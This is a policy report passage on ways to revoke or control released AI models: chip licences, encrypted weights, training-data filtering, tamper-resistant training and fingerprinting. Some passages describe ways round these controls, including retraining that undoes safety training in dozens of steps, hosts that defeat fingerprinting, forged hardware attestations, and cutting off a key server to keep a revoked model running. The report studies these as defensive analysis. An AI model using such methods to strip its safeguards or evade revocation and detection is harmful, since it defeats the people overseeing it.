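Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with US limits on sales to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

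The regulator does not appear to have published evidence that the H20 contains an off-switch. The dispute suggests that even a proposal in Congress can make foreign buyers, or at least their governments, suspicious of chips that have no lock.

Security may not have been the only motive. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing later discouraged its AI laboratories from buying Nvidia's better H200 chip to steer demand towards Chinese chips. If China wanted to support its own industry anyway, the questions about backdoors may have been partly a convenient justification, and Nvidia might have lost those sales without any talk of chip locks.

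### Chips already sold, and chips from someone else

A licence requirement introduced now would not cover the chips already in use. Petrie proposes adding the lock to some of them through a firmware update. Owners who refused might lose their warranty or find it harder to get permission to buy more chips. This could persuade a large cloud company that buys new chips every year. A company running smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and would not install the update.

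Older chips without locks would matter less as total computing power grew. If that total doubled every year, every new chip had a lock, and no old chips were retired, locked chips would provide half of all computing power after one year and 75% after two. Reaching 70% would take about 21 months. Aarne and Petrie would also count the older data-centre chips, recall some to fit locks, and inspect data centres for unregistered clusters. They admit that governments could still hide some.

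This arithmetic assumes that every chip maker takes part. CNAS argued in 2024 that only a few allied countries would need to agree, since the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through them. That concentration strengthens the proposal for now, but a Chinese company can buy processors from Huawei, and each improvement in those processors makes an American licence requirement easier to avoid. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may stop being so concentrated at about the time the licensing technology comes into wide use.

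CNAS also argues that chip locks could help American companies keep foreign customers. If the US government could stop a misused chip, it might allow sales that it would otherwise ban. A buyer in the Gulf might accept a locked Nvidia chip if the only alternative were no chip, but might not if a slightly slower chip without a lock were available, especially after seeing the US government cut off Fable 5 overnight.

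In China's case, the same defence bill would remove much of that incentive. It contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Nvidia could not win back those sales during the ban by adding a lock.

### Keys held by several states

The most serious objection to chip licences is that the state issuing them could withhold them from other countries in a trade dispute or a war, even if it had introduced them to control dangerous models. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely is political, because few governments would let another country decide whether their data centres run.

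The usual answer is to divide the power among several states, each with its own secret key. The effect depends on how many signatures a chip requires. If there are *n* states and a licence needs *k* signatures, a chip stops when at least *n* − *k* + 1 states refuse to sign. With five states, the choices look like this:

| Signatures needed to renew | States that must refuse to stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal to forge licences |
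|---|---|---|
| One | Five | One |
| Three | Three | Three |
| Five | One | Five |

Requiring one signature best protects chip owners against abuse, since no government can disable a chip while another is willing to license it. But one friendly government, or one stolen key, can keep a revoked model running. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery hardest and gives every government a veto over everyone else's computing. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version of that veto as a possible advantage, because it would give a country falling behind in AI a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Petrie's firmware design mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possible compromise.

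Dividing the licence keys is not enough if one company controls the firmware. In the firmware design, the chip maker signs a file that includes the regulators' public keys. Nvidia could sign a new file containing only one government's key, either by choice or because a government compelled it to. Wiring the keys into the circuit would prevent this, but the participating states would still have to trust the factory that made the circuit.

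Aarne and Petrie propose open designs, international inspectors in factories, and laboratory tests on a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one sabotaged device. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor and let the chip run only when both agreed. These measures would make secret sabotage harder, but they require more cooperation than the United States and China have shown over the H20.

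Even a well-designed system would enforce a revocation only if enough key holders supported it. If one signature were enough and China held a key, it could keep licensing the chips that ran a Chinese model after every other member had refused. If all had to sign, the United States alone could stop those chips, and China would have a strong reason to buy different ones.

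## Weights that need a key, and weights built to be safer once released

A developer can give customers their own copies of a model and still revoke them later if it encrypts the weights and makes each customer request the key repeatedly. To revoke a copy, the developer refuses the next request. This works until somebody obtains a decrypted copy. Developers that publish unencrypted weights have no key to withhold, so some try to leave dangerous abilities out of the model before release.

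### One session with an encrypted model

Encryption alone would not protect the weights for long. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer could then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by giving the processor a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. The processor can also produce a signed attestation identifying the hardware and the software running in that area.

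Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants to run an American developer's model without letting patient records leave the building. Under the design in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a session would have six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them, and writes a policy on which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The hospital starts the software in a protected virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one.
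3. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a new random number. The machine returns signed reports on its processor, AI chips and software, all tied to that number, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The verifier compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, altered software, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
5. If everything matches, a key server sends the model's key into the virtual machine over a secure connection.
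6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering the hospital's questions.

The design in Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* disables interactive logins, so the hospital's administrators cannot log in to the virtual machine. If they altered the software to allow logins, its measurements would change and the virtual machine would fail the fourth step. The developer never sees the patient records.

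### Making the permission run out

Nvidia's sequence ends once the model is running and includes no renewal. If the developer refused to issue any more keys, a machine already running the model could continue until someone restarted it.

To revoke the model reliably, the developer would need to add a seventh step. The software could request a new permission every 24 hours and erase the decrypted weights if it did not get one. A key is only a number and cannot expire by itself, so revocation depends on the approved software erasing the weights. Attestation shows the developer that the hospital has not removed the instruction to do so. The hospital must also be unable to set back the clock, as with a chip licence that ends on a fixed date.

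Frequent checks are feasible. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which each protected machine repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes. If permission to use a model lasted that long, use would end within 72 minutes of the last renewal.

Revocation also depends on where the key server is. In Nvidia's design, the developer loads its keys and policy onto a server on the customer's premises. This keeps the model available when the internet connection fails, but a customer expecting a revocation could disconnect the server from the developer and keep using the model. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lets developers retire old keys under their own policy, but this is of little use if they can no longer reach the server. A developer could avoid this problem by supplying only a few days' permissions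 at a time or by running the key server itself, but the hospital would then lose the model in a long network outage.

Encrypting the weights changes who has to recognise a revocation, because whoever issues the keys decides for everyone who holds a copy. A US order to an American developer could therefore stop the copy in Lyon. But if a developer in Hangzhou kept issuing keys, the same system would give a foreign regulator no help at all. (This is the kind of lock that the remote-restriction clause in the Stable Diffusion licence lacked.)

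### What the protection costs in speed

Two sets of tests give very different figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on one H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

| Test | Work | Loss of output speed |
|---|---|---|
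| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Answering with Mistral-7B | About 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Answering with Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, adjusted software | Answering | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s, adjusted software | Answering with a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, adjusted software | Answering with the same model | About 3% |
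| Asad and Grunseid, unadjusted software | Answering | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed. Their figures measure the extra capacity a customer needs. If chips run about 17% slower, the customer needs about 21% more of them to do the same work. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer.

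The slowdown comes mostly from communication, because the system encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chips and among the chips. Calculations on a chip run at almost normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction to a chip took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a simplified test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the instructions and sent them as a single batch, the step took only 4% longer. This explains how the same hardware can lose 1% of its speed in some cases and 35% in others.

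Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the technology appears to add little overhead. But their method is careful, because they ran each comparison on the same machine and changed only the protection. They did not measure the time needed for attestation and start-up, and frequent renewals would repeat at least the attestation. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a security feature, turned off, so a fully secured system might perform differently.

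### Products already on sale

Several companies now offer their best models inside customers' own data centres. According to Nvidia, by May 2026 Google was offering a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with confidential computing, and SpaceXAI planned to follow with its own models. Google Cloud aims its service at organisations that could not use the latest AI because they must keep their data on their own premises. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which introduces a report written with the security company Pattern Labs, gives protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to use the technology.

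In December 2026 Amazon began bringing Anthropic and OpenAI models to customers' data centres through its AI Factories product, as Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports. Customers reach the models through Bedrock, Amazon's managed AI service. Amazon's control of Bedrock might let it cut off a customer whether or not the weights are encrypted.

The companies promote these products as a way to keep weights secret and data private. No developer is known to have ended a customer's use by withholding a key, so the method's value for revocation is still theoretical.

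### What has to be trusted

The hospital that holds the machine is one of the parties the design has to guard against. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read the protected memory or copy the weights from a disk. It does not cover physical attacks, a dishonest key administrator, faulty software inside the virtual machine, or side channels (indirect clues such as timing).

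Physical attacks are a serious gap when the customer owns the building that houses the hardware. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory because encrypting it would make the model far too slow, so access controls protect them instead. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that requires physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server systems and could forge attestations. A customer could use a forged attestation to obtain the model's key on an unprotected machine.

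The developer also has to trust the chip maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that each Nvidia chip contains a unique secret key, and a chain of five certificates links it to Nvidia. The verifier checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. Nvidia could stop a chip from receiving new model keys by revoking its certificate. This would give Nvidia, or a government that could compel it, part of the power of a chip licence, but only over models that require attestation.

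A single theft of the decrypted weights defeats the scheme, because the copy needs no key and can be shared like any other file. The risk grows with the number of customers. If each of 200 customers independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice the risks are probably not independent, since a newly discovered flaw in one processor model could expose every customer who uses it.

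Encrypted weights suit a developer with a few dozen customers it knows well, such as hospitals and banks. They work much less well for mass distribution, because a determined attacker could become a customer.

### Other locks on weights

Researchers have proposed several other ways to distribute a model while keeping some control over it. These methods can support a revocation only if the holder needs the issuer's continuing cooperation.

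| Design | What the holder needs from the issuer | Whether the issuer can end use later |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with renewed permission | A renewal every few hours or days | Yes, until a decrypted copy leaks |
| Encrypted weights with a key at start-up | A key after each restart | Only when the machine restarts |
| Weights that work properly only with a password | The password, once | No |
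| Weights tied to approved hardware | Approval of the hardware | Only if the approval expires |
| A model split between the user's computer and the developer's server | The server's part of every answer | Yes, until someone reconstructs the missing part |
| Homomorphic encryption, which calculates on data without decrypting it | Encryption of every question | Yes, but only for small models so far |
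| Fingerprinted weights | Nothing | No |

Casper and colleagues discuss splitting, hardware locks and homomorphic encryption as possible steps before a full open release. They expect hardware locks and homomorphic encryption to help only in niche cases. Homomorphic encryption is currently practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, but large language models have billions. Splitting works with larger models but slows them down, because the two computers must communicate for every piece of an answer. In tests on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with a frontier model.

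Sentient, a project that aims to let owners of open models charge for their use, calls its design OML, for "open, monetisable and loyal". In the ideal form described in *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), anyone could download the model, but it would answer properly only if the owner gave permission for each question. The owner could therefore revoke the model by no longer giving permission.

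The first version, OML 1.0, is much weaker. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model as fingerprints, and companies that want to host it put down a deposit. If the owner finds a host using the model without permission, the host loses the deposit. The owner doesn't have to collect a fine abroad, because the host has already handed over the money. But the weights work without permission, so a host that accepts the loss can keep using them, and someone who got the file elsewhere hasn't put down a deposit.

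Gomes sees attestation and protected hardware as a middle way between open and closed weights, particularly for countries that cannot train their own large models. But a ministry that chose open weights so that no foreign company could cut it off would gain little from an encrypted model if a company in California supplied the key. The ministry would also need recent chips with the right protections, and Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with AI-capable chips in only 30 countries.

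### Leaving dangerous material out of training

There is less reason to recall a model that never learned how to do something dangerous. A developer can try to prevent that learning by removing certain documents from the training data. Casper and colleagues explain that this has to happen early because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, and removing it afterwards is difficult.

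O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. One version of the filter used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a smaller AI model to select which to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

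The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. To test how durable the effect was, the researchers retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

These are strong results for a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off. But the models were small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions well if the user gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the information, so connecting it to a search engine may supply some of what was filtered out.

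Other attempts have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one form of filtering was ineffective. They conclude that filtering can work well to remove whole areas of science but does much less to remove toxic language or knowledge of very narrow topics. They leave open whether it could limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

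The Chinese developer Moonshot has since tried this with hacking. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still 48 points above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November 2026.

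The difference between the two cases is plausible because a model can write good software without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer that wanted to remove most of a model's hacking ability might have to make it a worse programmer, and then customers would choose a competitor.

Filtering has a big advantage over a recall because it needs no one's cooperation after release. But the developer still has to cooperate during training, when a foreign regulator usually has the least influence. Filtering also works only against dangers that the developer foresaw.

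### Training a model to resist changes

Developers also train finished models to refuse dangerous requests or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Users who have the weights can undo this by retraining the model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that retraining so slow and expensive that most people give up.

Safety built into released weights has not proved very durable so far. Casper and colleagues found that people could consistently undo standard safety training and unlearning within dozens of retraining steps. Researchers who propose tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers tested those methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

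Even thousands of retraining steps may be a small obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that they could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable training data, but nobody has established how much this protects the model. Retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

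Developers rarely publish such tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes before release to see what it could do. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would learn more from such a test than from the model's refusals, because the refusals may not last. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for releasing open weights than for hosted models, since they cannot add safeguards after release.

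### Identifying a model that someone has renamed

Watermarks hidden in the weights can help show that a product runs on a revoked model. So can planted fingerprints, which are secret questions that the model answers in an unusual way. Investigators can also look for similarities that nobody planted, which is the only option for most models already in circulation.

These comparisons can be very accurate when the tester has access to the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open-weight models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. It also introduced a test for cases where someone has rearranged the weights to hide a model's origin.

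Usually an investigator can only send questions to a service and study its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their test found 80–90% of the derived models, and when it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90–95% of the time. If a regulator flagged 100 suppliers with this test, it might wrongly accuse five to ten of them, or more if the revoked model were rarer among the suppliers than derived models were in the study.

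Planted fingerprints can reduce false accusations because an investigator can ask several secret questions. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each unusual answer, and the answers were independent, its chance of giving five in a row would be one in 10 billion. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama without making it less useful. The fingerprints survived ordinary retraining.

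Fingerprints are much less reliable against someone who is trying to hide which model they are using. Later in 2025, some of the same researchers tested ten recent fingerprinting methods against a dishonest host in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and defeated all ten while keeping the models useful to customers. A match is therefore strong evidence that a service uses a particular model, but the absence of a match is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

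US federal agencies have been ordered to remove DeepSeek's models, and these tests could still help them find those models in their suppliers' products. A supplier that had unknowingly bought a renamed version of R1 would have no reason to disguise it, so a test would have a good chance of finding it. The agency could then cancel the contract. But an investigator cannot send questions to the same model if it runs on a private computer that outsiders cannot reach.
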